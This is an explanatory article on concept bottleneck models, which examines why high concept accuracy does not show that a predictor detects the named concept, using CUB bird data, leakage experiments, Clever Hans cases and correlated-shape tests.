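# What high concept accuracy shows, and does not show, in concept bottleneck models

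## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does its concept accuracy measure?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction in two steps. It first predicts concepts, which are properties that people have names for, such as "curved bill" in a photograph of a bird or "bone spur" in an x-ray of a knee. It then predicts the final label, such as the bird's species or the severity of arthritis, from the predicted concepts alone. Researchers usually record each concept as present (1) or absent (0).

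An ordinary image classifier maps pixels directly to a label, so a radiologist has no intermediate step to read or dispute. By 2009, some systems recognised faces and animals from named attributes, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this approach with modern networks and gave it its current name. It has spread quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, over 80% of which deal only with images.

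People often call concept bottleneck models interpretable by design. This is true only if the concept predictions are what their names suggest. Researchers usually support this by reporting concept accuracy, the share of concept predictions that match the concept labels.

### From pixels to species

A CBM computes ŷ = f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the input x into concept scores ĉ = (ĉ₁, …, ĉₖ), one for each of k concepts. The label predictor f turns those scores into the predicted label ŷ.

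In the bird identification model that Koh and colleagues built, g is Inception-v3, an image-recognition network that had already learned general visual features from a large photo collection. It takes in a photo's pixels and outputs 112 numbers, which a sigmoid function converts to scores between 0 and 1. For a photo of a black bird, the scores might include 0.97 for "black wing", 0.95 for "black bill", 0.80 for "medium-sized", 0.15 for "large" and 0.01 for "red belly" (invented values). Their f is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies every score by a learned weight and adds up the products. The model predicts the species with the largest sum, which here might be a crow. Raising "large" and lowering "medium-sized" while keeping the other 110 scores the same may change the prediction to a raven. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues,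 2022) uses this pair of birds to illustrate concept-based explanations.

The label predictor receives only the concept scores, not the photograph, which is why the architecture is called a "bottleneck". If two species have identical true values on all 112 concepts, no label predictor can distinguish them using those values. Knab and colleagues formally state the underlying assumption that, given the concepts, the label must be independent of the input. A concept set that lacks some of the information needed for the label is incomplete and violates this assumption.

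Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, name three goals of the design: interpretability (a person can see which concepts mattered), predictability (the concepts alone are enough to predict the label accurately) and intervenability (a person can correct the concepts). In a correction, called a concept intervention, someone replaces a predicted concept score with the value they believe to be true, and the model recomputes the label. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can set that score to "absent" and look at the new grade. Koh and colleagues found that simulated corrections of this kind usually reduced label errors.

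### Three ways to train the two stages

Training needs examples with both concept labels c and a final label y. Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes, and the meaning of a concept score depends on which one was used.

Independent training fits g to predict the concept labels from images, and separately fits f to predict the final label from the *true* concept labels. At test time, f instead receives g's predictions, which are graded scores rather than zeros and ones and are sometimes wrong.

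Sequential training fits g in the same way and then freezes it. It then fits f on the scores that g outputs, so f can adapt to g's tendencies and errors.

Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising a single loss, summed over the training examples:

L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong final labels, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary classifier; as λ grows without limit, the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds. Because the label loss also affects g in joint training, the score for "curved bill" can move away from its concept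 label when this improves species prediction enough to outweigh the added concept penalty.

### What concept accuracy counts

For n test images and k concepts, round each score to 0 or 1 and count the matches:

concept accuracy = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[round(ĉᵢⱼ) = cᵢⱼ]

The bracket equals 1 when the rounded score for concept j in image i agrees with the label and 0 otherwise. Concept error is one minus concept accuracy.

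Concept accuracy can be high even when a predictor ignores the image, because most concepts are absent from most images. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 photographs show a red belly. A predictor that always outputs "no" is 90% accurate. A second predictor that has learned to find 60 of the 100 red bellies, with 40 false positives, is 92% accurate.

Averaging over many concepts hides the problem further. If there are 100 concepts, each present in a tenth of the images, a model that predicts 80 of them perfectly and always answers "no" for the other 20 still has a mean concept accuracy of 98%.

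Balanced accuracy deals with this by averaging the success rates on each class. *AnyBottle* (2026) adopts this definition for datasets with unequal classes. The always-"no" predictor gets 0% of the red bellies and 100% of the others right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. The second predictor gets 60% and about 96% right, so its balanced accuracy is 78%. The two predictors differ by 2 points in accuracy but by 28 in balanced accuracy. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the predictor's scores without rounding them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept receives a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so a constant answer gets 0.5 however rare the concept is. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses the AUC averaged over concepts for this reason.

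Neither measure is reliable for very rare concepts. If 10 images in 1,000 show a concept and a predictor flags 100, including all 10, its balanced accuracy is about 95% although 90 of its 100 flags are wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which tests the metrics that researchers use to match descriptions to units inside a network, found that when units fired rarely, accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC all failed to penalise descriptions that were too generic. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of instances the predictor finds), passed the tests. In the example above, F1 is only 0.18.

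Plain accuracy can also make a useful predictor look worthless. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) trained a CBM to grade pain from the faces of sheep. Its pooled concept accuracy was 0.801, lower than the 0.869 achieved by always predicting the most common state. But the model recovered the rare states that indicate pain at 3.5 to 8.3 times their base rates. They recommend reporting balanced recall next to each concept's base rate.

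### Where the bird labels come from

Concept accuracy also depends on which labels count as correct, and in most of this literature the labels come from a single dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB). Its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species, collected through Flickr and filtered by crowdworkers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then annotated each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The group for belly colour, for example, has 15 options.

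These annotations are noisy. A single worker with no particular knowledge of birds annotated each image, and different workers might call the same belly red or rufous. Koh and colleagues cleaned the annotations in two steps. They first took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, because such attributes have too few positive examples to learn from. This left 112 of the 312 attributes.

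The resulting labels are class-level, meaning that every photograph of a species has the same ones. A crow whose wings are out of view is still labelled "black wing", and a species whose males and females differ in colour gets one set of colour labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge both exceptions and regard the approximation as mostly true, but Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, find that the class-level labels match the original per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. The procedure became standard. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) follows it, with 5,994 training and 5,794 test images, and states that voting improves overall performance. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same 112 class-level concepts.

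Radiologists assessed each knee x-ray in the 2020 experiments separately, so the labels are specific to each image. Concept accuracy on the x-rays therefore measures how often predictions agree with what a radiologist recorded for that image, while on CUB it measures how often they agree with the profile of the bird's species.

### The 2020 results

Koh and colleagues reported the following errors on held-out test data. The knee columns give root mean square error (RMSE) because that task has 10 graded concepts and a severity scale from 0 to 3. Its concept errors are on a standardised scale. The "standard" row is an ordinary classifier with no concept training. Its concept errors come from linear probes, which are simple predictors trained afterwards to predict the concepts from the classifier's internal activations.

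| Model | Bird label error | Bird concept error | Knee label RMSE | Knee concept RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the knee X-ray task, and joint training closed most of the gap to the standard model on the bird task. These results, with concept accuracy near 97%, were evidence that a model could be interpretable and still perform about as well as a standard one.

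The concept scores on CUB follow the labels closely, and the 97% accuracy is not an artefact of the base rate. Koh and colleagues put the imbalance between present and absent concepts at about 1 to 9 on average. If every concept had exactly that ratio, a predictor that always answered "no" would score 90%. The true figure may be lower, because the rarest concepts pull up the average ratio. They also weighted the training loss to make the network predict the rarer positive labels. The bottleneck models reached an average F1 of 0.92, against 0.77 for the linear probes, and a predictor that mostly answers "no" would score far below 0.92.

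They also tested the models on images with misleading backgrounds. In TravelingBirds, a variant of CUB, they pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and reshuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model got 63% of labels wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48 to 50% wrong, with a concept error of about 7%. Their explanation is that many species share each concept, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and its prediction depends less on any one of them. They add that this advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on how the images change between training and testing.

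### Wider bottlenecks and leakage

Later designs pass more information to the label predictor to try to recover label accuracy. A hybrid model adds unlabelled units beside the labelled concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. It learns one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability of the concept. When they compared these designs with ordinary CBMs, mean concept accuracy was similarly high for all of them on every dataset, but label accuracy differed by as much as 45% on one synthetic task. Concept accuracy therefore did not reflect how much additional information the label predictor received.

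Leakage is information about the label or other concepts that is in the concept scores or representations but not in the true concept values. It can occur even when each score is a single number. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from the data, trained a concept predictor on just two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The true concept values are "no" for every image, so they contain nothing about parity. A label predictor using the true values should have been right half the time, but theirs, using the scores, was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a four" varies with an image's distance from the network's boundary for fours, and that distance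 differs from digit to digit. In this setting, a predictor that always answers "no" has a concept accuracy of 100%.

Koh and colleagues treated concept accuracy as an estimate of how well the predicted concepts align with the true ones. They noted that perfect accuracy across all possible inputs would establish this alignment, but a real validation set may be skewed, and a model that has learned spurious correlations can then still score highly. This can happen because the formula uses only the labels and g's rounded scores, which carry no information about which part of the image produced them. A predictor that responds to the shape of the bill and one that responds to something else that appears alongside curved bills get the same mark on any image where their rounded scores agree.

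## When does a correct concept prediction count as detecting the concept?

Psychologists faced a version of this problem in Berlin in 1904. A horse called Clever Hans seemed to read, do arithmetic and name musical notes, answering his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that he reports in *Clever Hans* (1911).

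Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When nobody present could see the number card in front of Hans, the horse tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. In another series, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the result.

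The next tests used blinders. With large ones, Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 tests where he could not see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 tests where he could. With an earlier, smaller pair, it had often been unclear whether he was peering round the edge. If we count those doubtful trials as "not seen", his accuracy without sight of the questioner is about 53%. Several observers had concluded from such trials that he did not need to see anyone.

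The cue was a small movement of the head. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent over until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Another 26 tests of this kind had the same result.

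### Image classifiers with the same fault

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known machine-learning counterpart to Clever Hans in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They trained two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the test images, including those of horses.

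They then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through a model to divide its output among the input pixels. A heatmap of these shares indicates which parts of the picture contributed most. These were the horse and its rider for the neural network but, on some images, the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that category. Researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing this.

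A heatmap only suggests an explanation, so the researchers edited the images to test it. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the heatmaps automatically by similarity, to avoid inspecting thousands of them by eye. The Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways, all covered by one accuracy figure: from the horse and rider, from a tag in upright pictures, from a tag in wide pictures, and from hurdles and other riding equipment. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that preprocessing had added at the edges of the image, a fault that people looking through its heatmaps had missed.

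Newer models that learn general features from huge unlabelled collections have the same weakness. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a model of this kind for medical images. (*Nature Machine Intelligence* later published it as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.) They combined 2,597 chest x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none with COVID-19, with 535 from a mixed online collection. Balanced accuracy was 88.6%. The classifier got every NIH image right, but it flagged 40% of the cases without COVID-19 in the online collection as having it. PubMedCLIP had represented pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because both had text printed on them.

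Other models performed worse when their images were changed. A truck classifier built on CLIP, a general-purpose model related to PubMedCLIP, was 85.0% accurate on the original photographs and 80.5% accurate when every photograph had a logo on it. A simple detector of manufacturing defects relied on high-frequency noise in its images. When a better resizing method removed some of that noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

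### Right for the right reasons

These models are not "right for the right reasons" as Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) define it in their paper of that name. A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but to be right for the right reasons, it must also have learned rules that generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

One of their experiments isolates the difference using tiny generated images in two classes. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours; in the other class, neither was true. Either rule therefore classifies every image correctly, so accuracy on a test set drawn in the same way could not reveal which rule a network used. Their network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it. When they penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned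 the other rule.

A model can generalise to new data and still disagree with experts. Ross and colleagues recall a model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, intended to prioritise care for patients with pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. This was true in the records because those patients had received better care from the start. More records of the same kind would presumably have confirmed it. But a hospital that gave these patients lower priority because of the prediction would have withdrawn the care that reduced their risk.

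Designers of concept bottleneck models meant to solve this problem by showing the reasons for each prediction. If a model predicts "crow" from "black wing" and "black bill", an ornithologist can judge whether these are good reasons. But each concept score is also the output of a neural network, so we still need to ask what made the concept predictor give "black wing" a high score. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish this problem with the concept scores from leakage and bypass. Even if the label predictor uses only the displayed scores, those scores may come from features that no person would regard as evidence for the concept. Such features are proxies, cues that accompany the concept in the data and that the concept predictor uses in its place.

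Proxies are probably common. *Clarity* (2026), which proposes a combined measure of accuracy and interpretability for concept models, cites Lampert and colleagues (2014) as observing that classifiers routinely score well on localised or non-visual traits by using correlated context. An experiment by Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, suggests how accurate a probe can be using context alone. They trained linear probes to recognise 148 objects, such as dogs and buildings, from the activations of an ordinary image network. For each object, they then collected images in which the probe had wrongly detected it, and trained a second probe to recognise those images. The second probe was trained without any examples of the object, but it was right 74% of the time on average when tested on the object itself, against 81% for the normal probe and 50% for guessing.

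The two probes had also learned similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions), compared with 0.44 for the "sink" and "toilet" probes. Each probe was trained on only 50 positive and 50 negative images and could not change the network beneath it, so a concept predictor trained on thousands of labelled images may well depend less on context. Still, the result shows that 81% does not measure how often the probe found the object.

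### Four claims about a concept score

People who report high concept accuracy may have any of four claims in mind. The table states them for the concept "curved bill", from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The score matches the labels on new images like the training images. | Low balanced accuracy or F1 on such images |
| Stability | The score still matches when accompanying cues change. | More errors after someone changes a cue and leaves the bill alone |
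| Detection | The score depends on the bill and not on unrelated evidence. | A score that stays the same when a visible bill changes shape, or that moves when only something unrelated changes |
| Substitution | The score can stand for "curved bill" in explanations and corrections. | A label that responds to the score in ways that the shape of the bill cannot account for |

Concept accuracy on an ordinary test set is evidence only for agreement. Stability has to be tested separately for each cue. Hans answered other questioners as well as von Osten, and did as well in his stall as in the courtyard, so anyone who varied only the questioner and the place would have concluded that his ability was real. The TravelingBirds experiment is limited in the same way. When Koh and colleagues reshuffled the backgrounds, concept error was about 7%, compared with about 3% on ordinary CUB, which suggests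 that the predictors depended on the background to some extent but not heavily. The experiment doesn't test whether a bill predictor relies on other parts of the bird, because they moved to the new background along with the bill.

Establishing detection requires two tests. The score should fall when someone digitally straightens the bill and changes nothing else, and it should stay the same when someone changes the feet. As with the small blinders, a proxy that the experimenter has only partly removed can still support the right answer. A crude edit can also mislead in the opposite direction, since covering the bill with a grey box may lower the score because the box is an unfamiliar object.

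Substitution requires more than detection because a score can depend on the right features of the input and still give the label predictor information beyond the concept. In the handwritten-digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, the score for "is a four" presumably depended on the shape of the digit, but it also leaked information about whether the digit was odd or even.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, devised a test that bears on substitution. They trained several CBMs separately, then combined the concept predictor of one with the label predictor of another. If "curved bill" means something different in each model, the combination should fail. On CUB, with standard joint training and a substantial weight on the concept labels, swapping lowered species accuracy by only about half a percentage point.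 On artificial images of coloured shapes, where they reduced that weight, the original models stayed almost perfectly accurate while the swapped ones fell to chance.

Two predictors can pass this test by relying on the same proxy. If they were trained on the same photographs, both may have learned to infer the bill from the head or the plumage, and their scores would then be interchangeable. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez acknowledge that concept labels do not prevent predictors from using proxies. If wings always appear against a blue background in the data, a predictor may use the blue as evidence for "wings" no matter how closely its training follows the labels.

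### When an internal state represents a property

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what it takes for something inside a system to represent a feature of the world. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their answers into tests for neural networks. The activations of a network represent a property if they satisfy three criteria:

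- Information: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict the property from them on new inputs.
- Use: the network uses that information for its task. The test is to remove the information, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. The test is to find a failure, correct the information, and see whether the output improves.

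The model's output has to change in the expected way. Suppose a language model is given "the man with the children" to continue. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular or plural, then removing that information should make "is" and "are" about equally likely. A shift from "is" to "was" would not be the expected change. Harding's hypothetical example of misrepresentation is a model that classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the internal state to represent "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

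These tests are unusually easy to run on a CBM because an experimenter can change one concept score and leave the others alone. This change, called a concept intervention, is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation.

A proxy can pass all three tests. Suppose the "curved bill" score tracks the species instead of the bill. It still carries information about bills, since species differ in their bills, and removing it makes species predictions worse. When the model has mistaken the species, correcting the score may move the predicted label toward the right species. The tests support "this score represents a curved bill" and "this score represents membership of a curved-billed species" about equally well, because they mostly measure the score's effects, while detection depends on what produced the score.

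Harding requires an intervention to leave information about other properties approximately unchanged. She grants that this is hard when properties are correlated, and treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree. It is harder still for a CBM score, because a single number carries information about both the visible feature and the species, and any change to it alters both. Separating them requires images where the two differ, such as a photograph of a bird from a curved-billed species whose bill has broken off. A high score there is an error if the score is meant to describe the bill in the photograph, but correct if it is meant to describe the species, so researchers have to decide which before running the test.

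Papers disagree about whether the possibility of error should be one of the criteria. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three criteria to a toy network in which one variable tracks whether two faces have the same expression. It says some failures are naturally described as that variable misrepresenting two different inputs as the same. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion because it holds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the notion less general. This may be right for explaining how a language model works, but a CBM seems to need the criterion because its users are supposed to notice and correct wrong scores.

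### Is context not evidence too?

One might object that detection is the wrong requirement, because bills correlate with body shapes, and bone spurs with other signs of arthritis, so a predictor that ignored these regularities would discard information. People use them too. Saralajew and colleagues describe a CUB photograph showing only a bird's head, yet the annotator marked attributes of the body and tail. The Fisher vector classifier's use of hurdles is not obviously unreasonable either, because a brown blur above a hurdle is more likely to be a horse than the same blur in a kitchen.

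Illegitimate cues are also hard to define. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it is predictive of a concept but not causally necessary for it. Read strictly, this definition covers too much. A horse's head and legs would both be spurious, because either can be out of the frame in a photograph of a horse. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats spuriousness as dependent on the task. The water in the background is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their characteristics, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the water is the relevant evidence and the bird's features are spurious.

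The same survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise when people collect data. Waterbirds are found on water more often than landbirds are, but a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds is an accident of sampling. The objection is serious for correlations that hold in nature, but it fails for signatures, source tags and text on x-rays.

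For these, much of the objection is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a concept is present, given everything in the image, are

odds(concept | context, own evidence) = odds(concept | context) × P(own evidence | concept, context) / P(own evidence | no concept, context)

Suppose a bird's plumage and posture make a curved bill 90% likely, or odds of 9 to 1. If the bill is in plain view and looks straight, and such a view is 100 times more likely when the bill is straight than when it is curved, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, or about 8%. A predictor that made this update would still be detecting the bill, even though it also used context, while one that used only plumage and posture would stay at 90%. Detecting a concept should therefore not require ignoring evidence from elsewhere in the image. Context may set the starting probability, but the concept's own evidence should decide the prediction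 when it is clearly visible.

Now suppose a branch hides the bill. The last factor in the formula is then 1, so the probability stays at 90%. This estimate may be correct, but it means that the attribute is probably present, not that it was seen. The original CUB annotators recorded this distinction by rating their certainty about each attribute from 1 to 4, where 1 meant they could not observe it. A CBM's concept score does not record it, so a score of 0.9 could come from a slightly blurred bill or from an image with no visible bill.

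Sometimes it does not matter whether a correct prediction comes from detecting the concept. A crow has black wings even when a photograph does not show them, and someone searching a large archive for black-winged birds would find it useful to include such photographs. The same goes for estimating how common a trait is in a stable collection. For both tasks, people need good probabilities on familiar data, and agreement between predictions and labels is enough to justify relying on those probabilities.

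The difference matters when someone cares about exceptions. A doctor who asks whether an x-ray shows a bone spur usually knows already that the patient has arthritis and that spurs are common in arthritis. The doctor learns nothing about this knee from a score that only reflects how common spurs are, and the score will be wrong for the unusual patients. The difference also matters when the correlation may not last, either because the images will come from somewhere else or because people will act on the prediction, as with asthma and pneumonia.

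Whether a model detects concepts or infers them also affects how much evidence its explanation provides. Suppose a model predicts "crow" and lists three concepts, each ten times as likely in a crow as in the alternative. If they are independent observations, together they multiply the odds by 1,000. If the model inferred all three from one impression of the bird's head, they provide only as much evidence as that impression, perhaps a factor of ten. A label predictor can learn to allow for this overlap in training, but a person reading the list cannot see it and may mistake one guess about the species for three independent reasons to believe it.

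Finally, a person can check a score against the evidence only if the score depends on that evidence. Human experts also use context, but we can ask them whether they saw the wing or assumed its color. Someone who disputes a CBM's "black wing" score will look at the wing, but if the model based the score on the bird's head, looking there won't explain the score.

Saralajew and colleagues accept part of the objection, agreeing with Espinosa Zarlenga that leakage can be necessary when the concept set is incomplete, provided it is properly localised. They don't treat every gain in accuracy as a defect, but they hold that one has to know where the extra information comes from before calling it harmless. That seems right, and it applies equally to context.

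### Concepts that have no single location

The evidence for "curved bill" is easy to locate, but judging "large" takes more than the pixels of the bird, since a small bird close to the camera also fills the frame. The evidence for size includes how the bird compares with the leaves, branch or feeder beside it. These surroundings would be unrelated context for a bill, but they help show size, so a test that hid everything except the bird would wrongly penalise a predictor for using them. Often the evidence is missing. In one example from the CUB audit, the species-level labels include a size that the annotator could not judge from the photograph.

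One can still speak of detecting such concepts if one defines the evidence as what makes the concept true rather than as a region of the image. Tests that compare a score with a marked region need a formal definition of that region, and they work better for concepts about a bird's bill than for concepts about its size. To test "large", one could paste the same bird at two scales next to the same branch. The score should change even though the plumage and every other sign of the species stay the same.

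Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez point out that the meaning of "large", "expensive" or "damaged" can depend on the task. A scratch may count as damage to a camera lens but not to a delivery van. For these concepts, nobody can judge whether a predictor used the right evidence until someone has defined the word for that application.

Some traits leave no direct evidence in a photograph. If a model scores an animal as "nocturnal" from a picture taken in daylight, it must be inferring this from the kind of animal shown. No edit to the picture could change the animal's habits while leaving its appearance alone, so the predictor has nothing to detect. A high score can mean at most that the animal is probably nocturnal, even if the score agrees with the labels and stays correct when the background changes.

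## How can a predictor score highly on a concept it does not detect?

A concept predictor can infer a concept from other features even when the direct evidence for it is visible. Suppose a set of bird photographs has labels for "yellow belly" and "yellow breast", each present in half the images, and the two labels agree in 95% of images. A predictor that ignores the belly and predicts "yellow belly" whenever the breast is yellow would be 95% accurate if it always identified the breast colour correctly.

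On 1,000 test images, the predictor's answers match the belly label 950 times, so its concept accuracy is 95%. It is wrong on all 50 images where the belly and breast colours differ. Balanced accuracy and F1 don't reveal this problem, since both are also 95%. On a new collection in which the two colours are independent, the predictor is right half the time, the same as guessing.

Training can favour a predictor that looks at the breast over one that looks at the belly. Suppose the belly is often in shadow, so a predictor that looks at it is right 90% of the time. The breast is well lit, and a predictor that looks there reads the breast correctly 99% of the time. If the breast and belly match in 95% of images, the second predictor is right about the belly in 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1% of images, compared with 90% for the first.

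An ideal predictor would combine both cues. In this example, the odds that the breast cue is right are about 16 to 1, and the odds for the belly cue are 9 to 1. If their errors are independent, the breast cue is still 64% likely to be right when the two conflict, so the ideal predictor follows it. Its scores depend slightly on the belly, but after rounding they are identical to those of a predictor that ignores the belly, and concept accuracy counts only the rounded scores.

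### Many weak proxies can add up

Often no single concept is a good stand-in for another, but several together may be. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about this case and also tests which parts of an image concept predictors use.

Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, the target. It has s rules of the form "if known concept i has value r, predict value q for the target". Each rule is right at least 1 − α of the time when it applies, and each applies to at least a share β of images. Then some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

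ε ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The predictor constructed in the proof goes through the rules in order, follows the first one that applies, and predicts "absent" if none does. In its error bound, α + (1 − β)^s, the first term covers mistakes made by the rules and the second covers images to which no rule applies. With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 5, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03125, or about 0.081. A predictor could then be about 92% accurate on a concept without using any of that concept's own evidence. If the model's predictions of the other concepts have an error of up to δ, the bound rises by δ.

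The second term needs an assumption that the theorem does not state. The proof multiplies the probabilities that each rule fails to apply, which is valid if the values of the known concepts are independent. Suppose instead that the five rules rely on near-copies of one concept present in half the images. All five rules then fail to apply on the same half, and the final guess could be wrong on every image in it. The error could therefore exceed 50%, although the formula still gives 8%. The first term needs a similar assumption, that each rule is as reliable on the images left over by earlier rules as it is in general.

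Dependence can also make the true error smaller than the bound. In the belly example, "yellow breast, so yellow belly" and "no yellow breast, so no yellow belly" count as two rules, and exactly one applies to any image. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, but the actual error is 0.05. Bird concepts are far from independent, so the formula shows how weak proxies can combine but is a poor estimate of the error on real data. The theorem shows only that an accurate predictor of this kind exists, and training might instead find one that detects the concept.

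### Birds, traffic signs and 3D shapes

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) tested what concept predictors learn to detect. They trained concept predictors, without label predictors, on CUB and on a German benchmark of 50,000 traffic sign images. For each pair of concepts, they divided the test images into dependent samples, where both concepts are present or both are absent, and independent samples, where only one is present. A predictor that detects its own concept should do about equally well on both groups of images.

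On CUB, balanced accuracy on the independent samples fell as the correlation between the two concepts rose. It was lowest for the 119 pairs with correlations above 0.6, such as a yellow belly and yellow underparts. For negatively correlated pairs the pattern reversed, as expected, because the unusual images are then those with both concepts or neither. Most pairs left little room for this kind of error, since about 4,000 of the 5,100 testable pairs had correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. But the test cannot detect the use of one important proxy, the species itself. CUB's class-level labels follow from the species, so a predictor that recognised the species would be right on both dependent and independent samples.

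The traffic signs gave weaker evidence. Many sign concepts occur only in fixed combinations (an octagon always comes with the word "stop"), so only 18 of the 903 pairs had enough varied images to test. The trend in these pairs appeared similar, but the margins of error were wide.

One pair of concepts also showed that the comparison can mislead. The concepts "number 1" and "number 2" have a correlation of 0.64, and only "number 2" was less accurate on independent samples, which suggests that its predictor was relying on the 1. But when Heidemann and colleagues edited a sign, erasing the 1 barely changed either concept's score, while erasing the 2 changed both. They think the predictors may have used other features that a comparison of two concepts cannot capture. When the bill was removed from a bird in a CUB photograph, the model still confidently predicted concepts describing the bill,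 and it predicted two of them even when the whole head was removed.

They also generated images of 3D shapes, because correlations are hard to control in real photographs. Each image contained two to four shapes from a set of six: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball with flat faces). They made training sets in which one pair of shapes was correlated and the rest were not, then tested every model on uncorrelated images. The table gives some of the results for pairs that always appeared together in training.

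| Pair always together in training | Accuracy on first shape | Accuracy on second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere and torus | 43.3% | 99.3% |
| Icosphere and torus | 43.1% | 99.5% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

In the first three rows, the model learned one shape almost perfectly and used it to predict the other. The low scores are close to what this explanation implies. If the test images contain two, three or four different shapes drawn at random, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of images. A sphere predictor that detected toruses instead would then be right 44% of the time.

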